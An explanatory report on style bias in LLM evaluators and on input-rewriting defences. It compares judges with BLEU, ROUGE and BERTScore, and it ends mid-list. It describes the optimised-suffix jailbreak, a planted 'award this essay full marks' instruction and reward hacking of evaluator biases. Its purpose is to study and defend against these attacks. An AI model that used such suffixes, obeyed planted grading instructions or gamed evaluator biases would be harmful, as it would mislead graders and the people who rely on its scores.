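# Style bias in language-model evaluators and the harm that input-rewriting defences do to benign inputs

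## What are LLM evaluators and input-rewriting defences?

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, produces text one small piece at a time, at each step estimating which piece is likely to come next. Companies built LLMs to write and converse, and researchers soon began using them to grade text too. An LLM evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is an LLM prompted or trained to score or compare texts, such as answers from other models, student essays, or anything else that used to need a human reader.

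An input-rewriting defence alters an input before a model reads it, to disrupt any content an attacker has planted there. The change may be large, as when another model paraphrases the whole input, or too small for a human reader to notice.

People who use LLM evaluators hope that a score depends on what a text says and not how it is worded, while people who rewrite inputs for safety hope to change the wording without changing anything that matters. Both rely on assumptions about how a model's output responds to wording, so this report covers them together.

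### How an LLM evaluator works

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text to be graded, C is the context around it (usually a prompt with instructions), and ⊕ means joining the two. The model P generates text from the joined input, and E is the resulting verdict, which can be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence. The model produces the verdict as it produces any other text, by continuing the prompt, so any feature of x can influence the verdict, including features not mentioned in the instructions.

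Pointwise evaluation scores one text on its own. A minimal prompt would be:

> Here is a question: {question}. Here is an answer to it: {answer}. Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for how correct, complete and relevant it is. Give a short reason, then the number.

Pairwise evaluation chooses the better of two texts:

> Here is a question: {question}. Here are two answers to it, A: {first answer} and B: {second answer}. Which one answers the question better? Reply with A, B or "tie".

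Prompts in actual use are longer but have the same shape. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 100 models with one another takes 4,950 comparisons per question, while pointwise scoring takes only 100 scores. But pointwise scores may miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to shift more when the evaluator model changes.

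In pairwise evaluation, the verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues gave evaluators pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. The usual remedies are to randomise the order, or to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree.

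Some evaluators also receive a reference answer, which helps most when the evaluator is prone to accept wrong solutions. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged an incorrect answer to be correct 14 times with the default prompt and 3 times when given a reference solution.

### Where people use them

LLM evaluators were first used in benchmarks, because open-ended questions have no single right answer for a program to check, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. That result greatly helped the method gain acceptance.

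Developers also use evaluators in training. A reward model, trained on preference data to give text a numerical score, can score another model's outputs so that training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. More recently, developers have used ordinary LLM evaluators with written rubrics for this purpose. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different evaluators in turn, and the choice of evaluator alone produced a substantial spread in the final scores. An evaluator's quirks matter more in training than on a leaderboard because the next model can learn them.

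LLM evaluators are also used to grade submissions. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, a tool from Singapore's Education Ministry that comments on school essays. Teachers review, edit or reject its suggestions. One teacher finds that it saves him a lot of time, but he leaves its grading function off and marks the final work himself. Evidence from universities suggests that full automation is premature. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that three frontier systems, tested on more than 750 psychology essays, matched the human degree classification about half the time. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared several models with human markers on exam questions, essays and scientific plots, and found that performance depended sharply on the task. They also point out that a marking system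 can reproduce the overall distribution of human marks and still put individual scripts in the wrong order.

### AlpacaEval and the win rate

Many of the measurements in this field are win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that tests how well a model follows general instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it works. There are 805 fixed instructions. The model under test and a baseline model each answer all of them, and an LLM evaluator compares the two answers to each instruction and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, as a percentage:

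win rate(m, b) = 100 × average over instructions x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

where z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b, and f is the evaluator's probability. With only four instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the win rate would be 55%. The baseline's win rate against the tested model would then be 45%, and any model scores 50% against itself.

A win rate can only be interpreted relative to its baseline. According to *AlpacaEval*'s documentation on PyPI, the first version compared models with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, while version 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo and also changes the evaluator. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, scores 26.5% on the first version and 2.6% on the second. A win rate also doesn't measure accuracy. A drop of five points means that the evaluator now prefers the baseline's answer in the equivalent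 of about 40 more of the 805 comparisons, and the model's answers in those comparisons may be wrong or just shorter.

The benchmark ranks models well. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between anonymous models. The benchmark's agreement with people on single comparisons is harder to interpret. On about 650 instructions with four human annotations each, the first version's GPT-4 evaluator agreed with the majority of the annotators 69.2% of the time, according to the documentation. The figure was 65.7% for a single human and 62.2% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. So an evaluator can agree with human raters fairly often while responding largely to length, partly because the raters do too.

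### Style and substance

Substance is what a text says and whether it is correct, complete and relevant. Style covers the features of presentation that can change while the content stays the same, such as formatting, length, tone and confidence. Take the question of why ice floats. One answer might run:

Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. As water freezes, its molecules settle into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more space.

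Another might run:

Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. As water freezes, its molecules settle into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more space.

A teacher marking for physics should give these the same mark. If an evaluator does not, and style was no part of what it should grade, the difference is style bias. A simple model in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the idea precise. It treats an evaluator's score J as a sum:

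J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the response, B is the combined effect of the evaluator's biases and ε is random noise. Two answers with the same substance have the same r. Average over enough trials to remove the noise, and whatever gap remains between their scores is a gap in B. If the score also serves as a training reward, the trained model can earn more of it by raising B and leaving r where it was.

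Zheng and colleagues built a pair of this kind from an answer about molecular biology. The original listed two processes, transcription and translation. The padded version listed both twice, first in reworded form, and added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded version, citing its detail, although the standard pairwise prompt in that work includes an instruction to disregard length. GPT-4 detected the repetition and chose the original.

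In practice, style bias is usually hard to separate from a legitimate preference. When Dubois and colleagues asked AlpacaEval's baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%; when they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Some of that swing is surely style bias, but a fuller answer may also contain more that is true and useful. Whether a preference counts as bias also depends on the purpose of the grading. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has the judge assess whether a response is well organised and easy to understand, so rewarding a helpful layout is legitimate there.

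### Tokens and perplexity

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and passes the language model a number for each. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The tokenizer's designers start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given string always produces the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

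The same vocabulary also allows other splits. If "cat" is normally one token, it could also reach the model as c+at, ca+t or c+a+t, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. All of them decode to the same string. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) observes that any difference in a model's output between these versions must therefore come from the splitting alone.

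Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given language model. It depends on the probability that the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. Three tokens with a probability of 1/1000 each would give a perplexity of 1,000. Perplexity is low for familiar, fluent text and high for gibberish, but it always depends on the model as well as the text.

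### Adversarial inputs and the idea of rewriting them

An adversarial input is crafted to make a model do something its operators meant to prevent. Some attackers write theirs by hand, as a persuasive story or a false instruction, and others use an optimiser. The best-known early optimised attack, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, appends a 20-token suffix to a request that a model would refuse. A search program then swaps tokens in the suffix over 500 steps and keeps the changes that make a compliant reply more probable. The resulting suffix looks like gibberish, with runs such as "rabb cette DDRarp instruct".

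Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested simple defences against this attack. The suffixes have very high perplexity, so a filter that rejects inputs above a perplexity threshold caught practically all of them. It also rejected 6 to 9% of ordinary instructions, depending on the variant, which Jain and colleagues thought was too many for a filter used on its own. A suspicious input can instead be rewritten, so that the user isn't turned away.

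Input-rewriting defences are based on the idea that an optimised suffix works only as an exact sequence of tokens. The search that produced the suffix chose those tokens for their effect on the model's calculations, regardless of their meaning. A paraphraser that preserves meaning will therefore probably drop the suffix. Breaking up the tokens leaves the text unchanged but gives the model a different sequence from the one the search found.

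Early results partly supported this argument. Jain and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, paraphrasing cut the rate from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. Breaking up tokens cut it only to 52%. The argument is also much weaker for attacks in plain language. If a student hides "award this essay full marks" in a submission, a faithful paraphrase will keep the instruction.

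Input-rewriting defences come in three kinds:

- A paraphrasing defence has another model restate the input in new words. The string changes, and the meaning should survive.
- Retokenization splits the same string into other, usually smaller, tokens than the canonical ones, for example "study" and "ing" in place of "studying". A common method skips some of the tokenizer's merges at random.
- Token substitution replaces, masks or alters some words or characters, and so changes the string itself. The defender hopes that the damage ruins a finely tuned attack while the rest of the text stays readable from context.

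Most inputs to such a defence are benign, meaning they contain no attack. The loss of quality or accuracy that the defence causes on these inputs is its benign cost, and researchers have repeatedly found one. A question-answering model should answer a faithful paraphrase as well as it answers the original. An evaluator that grades substance should give a reworded essay the same mark, but one that grades prose should change the mark, because the paraphraser has replaced the prose. This raises the question of how closely models meet these expectations when an input's wording changes but its meaning does not.

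## What do LLM evaluators recognise that n-gram metrics miss?

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "on Monday" is a 2-gram. N-gram metrics score a candidate text by counting the n-grams it shares with a human-written reference. This takes little compute, gives the same score every time and needs no language model. But only exact matches count, so a good synonym lowers the score as much as a wrong word does.

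### How BLEU and ROUGE work

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translation. Its core is a precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

p_n = Σ min(count of g in the candidate, count of g in the reference) / Σ count of g in the candidate

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams g of length n in the candidate. Taking the minimum "clips" the count, so repetitions of a word beyond the number in the reference get no credit. If the reference mentions Monday once, the candidate "Monday Monday Monday" has a word precision of 1/3 with clipping and 1 without it.

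A candidate could still do well by being very short, since the two words "on Monday" are perfectly precise too. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty that depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BLEU usually uses n-grams of up to four words. A two-word candidate for a seven-word reference has a brevity penalty of exp(−2.5), or about 0.08. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where the counts and lengths are totals over all the sentences.

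ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, is a family of metrics for summaries. A summary should include the main points of the reference, so ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains:

ROUGE-N = Σ min(count of g in the candidate, count of g in the reference) / Σ count of g in the reference

Here the sums run over the n-grams in the reference. Many papers now report an average of ROUGE's recall and the matching precision.

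### A false sentence can beat a true one

Suppose the reference is "The company fired its director on Monday." Candidate A is "The company hired its director on Monday." Candidate B is "On Monday the firm dismissed its head." Ignoring capital letters, the counts come out like this:

| | Shared words | Shared word pairs | BLEU with N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
| B (true) | 4 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0.31 |

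All three sentences have seven words, so the brevity penalty is 1, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 equal the fractions in the table. The gap is wider with the usual N = 4. A scores 0.49, while B scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, which makes its product of n-gram precisions zero. Standard software adds a small smoothing term to avoid zeros, but A still scores higher than B.

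The false sentence scores higher because it matches the reference in every word except the one that makes it false. Replacing "hired" in A with "dismissed" makes the sentence true but doesn't change the score, since neither word appears in the reference. Metrics that count runs of characters, such as chrF, do even worse on this pair of words, because "hired" shares four consecutive letters with "fired".

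Additional references help a little, since a second reference containing "the firm" and "dismissed" would raise B's score. But a sentence of ordinary length has far more acceptable rewordings than anyone can write down, and A would still score highly against the original reference.

### Representing meaning in context

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusts it layer by layer according to the surrounding tokens. The word "head" gets one vector in a sentence about a firm dismissing its head and another in a sentence about a head injury. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors, so a model can relate "dismissed" to "fired" even though they are spelled differently.

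Evaluators use this in several ways. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, distinguish embedding-based, probability-based and output-based methods. BERTScore, a well-known embedding-based metric, computes the cosine similarity between every token i of the candidate and every token j of the reference:

s_ij = f(t_i) · f(r_j) / (‖f(t_i)‖ ‖f(r_j)‖)

where f gives a token's vector in context. Each token then takes the similarity of its best match in the other text, and averaging these gives a precision and a recall. B gains a lot from this, because "firm" can match "company" and "dismissed" can match "fired". It may still lose, since people also use "hired" and "fired" in much the same contexts and the vectors for those two words can be close. As Wang and colleagues note, an embedding-based method still measures how much an answer resembles the reference.

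Probability-based methods score a text by how likely a model is to generate it, for example when given the reference. Output-based methods, the LLM evaluators discussed so far, ask a model for a verdict. An LLM evaluator processes the reference and the candidate in one prompt, so its representation of "hired" in the candidate can depend on "fired" a few lines earlier. Training also teaches the model to distinguish the two words. A story in which a company hires a director continues differently from one in which it fires a director, and a model that confused them would predict the next words badly. So a capable evaluator, asked which candidate agrees with the reference, should choose B.

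G-Eval, from 2023, was an influential early method of this kind. It has the model write out evaluation steps, then samples several scores and averages them. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated by people, its scores matched the human ratings more closely than earlier metrics did, though the models it used are now several generations old.

### Grading without a reference

Unlike an n-gram metric, an LLM evaluator can often score a candidate without a reference, because it can check the candidate against the source text, the question, or what it learned in training. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" translated as "I don't speak Spanish!". An evaluator that knows Italian can see that the speaker should be "we" and the language Italian.

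An LLM evaluator does need something to check against. Without a reference or source article, nobody could tell whether the company hired or fired its director. When the evaluator has to work out the right answer itself, its own ability limits its grading. This is why GPT-4 accepted many wrong mathematics solutions until Zheng and colleagues gave it a reference solution.

N-gram metrics can also outperform a neural metric when its underlying model represents the language poorly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three systems translating Fongbe, a West African language. Human ratings ranged from 1.03 to 2.20, but BERTScore gave all three systems between 0.832 and 0.884, apparently because its model represents Fongbe poorly. The system that people rated best also had the highest scores on BLEU and the character-based chrF++. Three systems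 is a very small sample, but the same failure is plausible for any language that is rare in a model's training data.

### Agreement with human graders in translation

The largest regular comparison of automatic metrics with human grades is in machine translation. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition in which metrics and evaluators score translations that human annotators also grade. In 2025 the organisers also prompted 12 general-purpose LLMs to grade translations without examples or reference translations.

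Lavie and colleagues report how well metrics agree with human grades at two levels. At the system level, they use soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the metric and the human grades favour one translation system over the other in each pair. At the segment level, where a segment is roughly a paragraph, they measure the share of pairs of translations of the same segment that the metric orders as the human grader did. A tie in the metric's scores counts as correct only if the human grades tie too. The figures below are averages over 14 language pairs.

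| Evaluator | How it works | Sees a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted LLM | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | prompted reasoning model | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompted LLM | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | character overlap | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | word overlap | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | embeddings | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
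| Sentinel-cand | trained model, sees only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | trained model, sees only the source | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The best LLM evaluators were clearly ahead at ranking systems, but on single passages chrF and BLEU beat every general-purpose LLM. This was surprising because three months earlier, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had described chrF++ as a surface-level metric that, like BLEU, repeatedly correlates poorly with human judgments. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages, and call for further analysis.

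Some of the reversal probably arises because the overlap metrics had a reference and the prompted LLMs did not. TASER, an evaluator built on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.549 at the segment level with a reference and 0.499 without one. That difference of 0.05 is equal to most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and chrF.

Ties are another likely cause of the low segment-level figures. Sentinel-src doesn't take the translation as input, so it must give every translation of a passage the same score. Its 0.193 is roughly what an evaluator gets by always declaring a tie. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the prompted LLMs, got 0.176, and an evaluator that guessed an order would do much better. LLMs tend to give round numbers, and one that gives five translations a score of 85 gets nearly all the comparisons between them wrong, even if 85 is a sensible grade for each. The scoring procedure can treat small differences as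 ties, but it can't break existing ties. The low figures are therefore partly due to coarse scores, and they are weak evidence that LLM evaluators assess passages less well than chrF does.

Overlap metrics also depend heavily on the quality of the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which human graders ranked the reference above every system with pairs in which they ranked it in the middle. System-level agreement was lower in the second group by 0.151 for BLEU and 0.152 for chrF, but by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1.

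The results for very bad translations are more mixed. Some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script. For each metric, the organisers chose the cut-off that best identified translations with a human score below 10 out of 100, and measured the result with F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were bad. On English to Serbian, where some systems used the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, a second human annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 73%, BLEU 18% and chrF 17%. On English to Egyptian Arabic, BLEU and chrF both scored 80%, slightly above Claude 4's 77%, while the human annotator scored 98%.

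### Newer evaluators and the 2026 results

The segment-level reversal did not last. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces official results from the 2026 competition for eight language pairs:

| Evaluator | Sees a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
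| spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts word pieces | yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |

The segment-level numbers can't be compared directly with those of 2025, because the measure changed to Pairwise Difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced. It takes pairs of translations of the same passage and correlates the difference in the metric's scores with the difference in the human scores, so the size of a difference counts as well as its direction. The references also changed. According to the WMT (2026) task description, professional translators wrote them from scratch in 2025, but they now came from corrected machine translations or from synthetic generation and selection. It is hard to say how much of the new ranking comes from better evaluators and how much from these changes.

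Strong LLM evaluators beat n-gram metrics on this task, but some evaluators built on weaker models do not. An evaluator built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, reached only 0.510 at the segment level in 2026, well below chrF.

LLM evaluators can also locate the errors in a text, which a single overlap score can't do. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The best evaluator, which merges the outputs of three LLMs, located errors with an F1 of 52.1%, compared with 45.5% for a human expert measured against other experts. It found 82% of the serious errors the experts had marked, while a human expert found 65%. These models are apparently worse at weighing errors against one another than at finding them, since the evaluator agreed with the experts on the better of two translations 69.3% of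 the time, compared with 75.3% for a human expert.

### Where counting does nearly as well

Outside natural-language translation, the advantage of LLM evaluators over n-gram metrics depends heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues took 50 instructions from each of three software-engineering datasets, had code models answer them, and graded the 450 answers by hand. They compared these grades with automatic scores using Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. For translating code between programming languages, the best LLM evaluator reached 0.81, while the n-gram metric chrF++ reached only 0.34. The gap was much smaller for writing code from a description, where the scores were 0.69 and 0.65. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best LLM evaluators could potentially replace human graders in certain software-engineering tasks. But when these evaluators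 had to choose between two answers, they often gave inconsistent verdicts if the order was swapped.

The large gap on code translation makes sense, because two programs can do the same job with quite different code, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference.

In a study of German law examinations, an overlap metric tracked human grades nearly as well as an LLM evaluator did. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, built a benchmark of legal cases and had three reviewers grade 45 solutions without knowing where they came from. The solutions covered 15 cases, each with one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person with AI help and one by an LLM. The LLM evaluator, GPT-5.4-mini with a detailed rubric and a reference solution, correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average grade. METEOR, an overlap metric like BLEU, correlated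 at about 0.72. With only 45 solutions, this difference is well within chance, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.5 to 0.8.

Nagl and colleagues attribute the strong performance of overlap metrics to the way German lawyers learn to write. A solution names the legal rule, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and states the result. A correct solution will therefore use much the same statutes and terms as the reference, in much the same order, while one that misses the relevant rule will lack those words.

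Nagl and colleagues tested whether the LLM evaluator simply favoured answers that resembled the reference it was given. They subtracted the human grade from the evaluator's grade and correlated the difference with overlap. The correlation was negative, so the evaluator gave less credit for overlap than the humans did. Either the humans were too generous to textbook phrasing or the evaluator undervalued something that goes with it, and we can't tell which from the grades alone.

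### BLEU as a training reward

If BLEU tracks quality only loosely, training models to maximise it should work poorly. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested this by training models to follow general instructions, using each answer's BLEU overlap with a reference answer as the reward. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same instruction and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

Matching a single reference worked nearly as well as using a reward model even on creative tasks, where many different answers are acceptable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained in this way scored 66.7 on these tasks, compared with 67.2 for the same model trained with a reward model and 60.4 after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. References generated entirely by AI also worked well. Random rewards, which other researchers had found to improve some Qwen models at mathematics, brought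 no meaningful gains in general instruction following, so the overlap with references must have carried real information.

For GRPO to work, the reward only has to rank a model's own answers to the same instruction correctly more often than not. Of these answers, the one that overlaps most with a strong reference will usually be on topic, complete and of suitable length. BLEU can therefore misrank many individual pairs, such as the company and its director, and still improve the model over thousands of instructions.

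Some translation systems are tuned against popular neural metrics. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been tuned this way from the WMT data, the system-level agreement of COMET-22, a widely used trained metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. Few developers now optimise for BLEU, which may explain some of its recent good performance. If training on it became common, a high BLEU score would be a weaker sign of quality than it is today.

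### When overlap is a good proxy

These results fit together fairly well. N-gram overlap works when the range of right answers is narrow and the reference is good, because most departures from the reference are then mistakes. Legal solutions with a fixed structure meet the first condition. Professional translations meet at least the second, and BLEU's agreement drops when references are weaker, which shows how much reference quality matters.

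Averaging over a whole test set also helps, because much of the luck in matching the reference's words cancels out, leaving a rough measure of quality. Small differences in score still mean little. In the 2025 data, two systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU points (on a scale of 100) before there was an 80% chance that human grades would differ significantly in the same direction.

N-gram overlap metrics fail when a good answer can take many forms, when the reference is poor, or when a small change reverses the meaning. Such a change may affect only a word or two, as with a negation, name, dose or date. A medical summary that changes 5 mg to 50 mg loses one single-word match and a few longer n-gram matches, about as many as it would lose for a harmless rewording. A strong LLM evaluator has an advantage in these cases that counting more n-grams would not provide.

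### What agreement with humans leaves open

Higher agreement with human graders shows that an evaluator responds to more of what the graders respond to, but not that it rewards only substance. Human graders also respond to style, as the success of the longer-answer rule on AlpacaEval suggests.

The simple model of an evaluator's score as true quality plus bias plus noise makes the problem easy to see. Suppose that human grades equal r + b, where r is true quality and b is the graders' taste for a certain style, and that the two vary independently with a variance of 1 each. Now compare two imaginary evaluators, both with added noise ε of variance 1:

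| Evaluator's score | Correlation with human grades | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| r + ε | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| r + b + ε | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The evaluator that shares the humans' taste in style agrees with them far more often but is a worse guide to quality. A study that reported only agreement with humans would therefore recommend the wrong evaluator. Real graders are surely less swayed by style than the ones in this example, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

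The Sentinel-cand baseline shows how far surface features can go. It scores a translation without the source or a reference, so it can't check whether the translation says the right thing. Its segment-level agreement with the human grades in 2025 was still 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489. Fluent translations are often accurate, so a scorer can agree with human grades a good deal by judging fluency alone. At the system level, Sentinel-cand's agreement was 0.572 against GPT-4.1's 0.849, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was using much more than fluency. Test sets designed to mislead evaluators exposed the corresponding weakness, and Lavie and colleagues list fluent but irrelevant text among the things that still mislead current evaluators.

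Consistency doesn't prove that an LLM evaluator judges well either. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations out of 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. The figure for ten runs of Tencent's own LLM evaluator was only 3.3. But every run shares the evaluator's preferences, while preferences differ between annotators, so we would expect the runs to vary less whether or not the evaluator is biased.

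N-gram metrics also favour a particular style, that of the reference's writer. An answer that copies the reference's length, stock phrases and order of points shares more n-grams with it and so scores higher. To find out how much an LLM evaluator's verdict depends on style, researchers have to change a text's style while keeping its content fixed, and see how much the score changes.

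## Which features of style change the scores, and by how much?

### Markdown and plain prose

Most chatbots format their answers in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether this formatting alone changes an evaluator's verdict. (Liu, Harrington and colleagues wrote an unrelated paper with the same title.) Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, and produced each answer in both markdown and plain prose. Five evaluators compared the two versions in both orders. They could choose either version or declare a tie, and a tie was always the right verdict because the content was the same.

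A signed bias score summarises the verdicts:

b = P(evaluator chooses the markdown version) − P(evaluator chooses the prose version)

The score runs from −1 to 1. An evaluator that chose markdown in 80 of 100 comparisons, chose prose in 8 and declared a tie in 12 would score 0.72. An evaluator would score 0 if it always declared a tie or if it chose each version equally often.

| Evaluator | All questions | Mathematics | Coding | Facts | Instructions | Creative writing |
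|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

Four of the five evaluators clearly preferred markdown. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time on factual and mathematical questions. Each topic figure is based on only ten pairs, so small differences between topics mean little, but all five evaluators favoured markdown least on creative writing. Headings and bullet points suit a set of facts better than a story, so some of the preference may be reasonable.

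To see whether people share the preference for markdown, Soumik and one volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs, without knowing which version would come first, and picked the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four evaluators between 73% and 97%. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, so they had no strong shared preference for either format.

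This comparison is weak because it used only two people, one of whom had designed the study. Soumik puts the margin of error on the 57% at 13 points either way, so the true human rate could be as high as 70%, just below Llama's 73%. The gap for the two Gemini models, at 90% and 97%, is too large for these problems to explain. People do respond to style in general, though. When Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted the public's votes for length and style, its ranking shifted noticeably, with GPT-4o-mini falling and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising.

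The signed score measures how often style decides between equal answers, not how large a difference in quality style can outweigh. An evaluator with a faint preference for bullet points could still score 1.00, because nothing else separates the two versions. Soumik's results on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, are more informative here. Over about 200 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better answer 83.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 74%, GPT-4o 73.4% and Llama 66.5%. So the evaluators that most preferred markdown were also the hardest to mislead. With five models this could be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that a preference for markdown makes an evaluator easier to fool.

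### Length

Soumik also tested padding by having Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborate on short answers without adding facts, which lengthened them from 64 words to 178 on average. A positive score here means that the evaluator preferred the longer answer.

| Evaluator | Preference for the longer answer (50 pairs) | Chose the complete answer over a cut one (25 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
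| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

With 50 pairs, chance can move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore preferred longer answers, while the other three may have had no preference. The difference between Llama and Claude is probably real, so a length correction tuned on one evaluator could be wrong for another.

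For the last column, Soumik cut long, thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five evaluators nearly always chose the complete version, so they can detect when a longer answer has more content.

The padding test is flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. The paper also still contains a claim from an earlier version that all the evaluators prefer concise answers. In that version, the longer answer was confused with the one in a fixed position. The figures in the table have been corrected.

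The grading prompt also affects a model's length bias. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score moved from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

### Fifteen versions of the same scientific idea

Real texts differ in more than layout and length. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built a benchmark called SciStyleBench to test the rhetoric that researchers use to promote their ideas. They took 600 ideas from papers at two large machine-learning conferences and had the model DeepSeek-V3 produce 15 variants of each:

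- Three variants are controls: the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version with the rhetoric removed.
- Five change only the style, by making the text wordier, grander or more confident, or by stressing its novelty or its applications.
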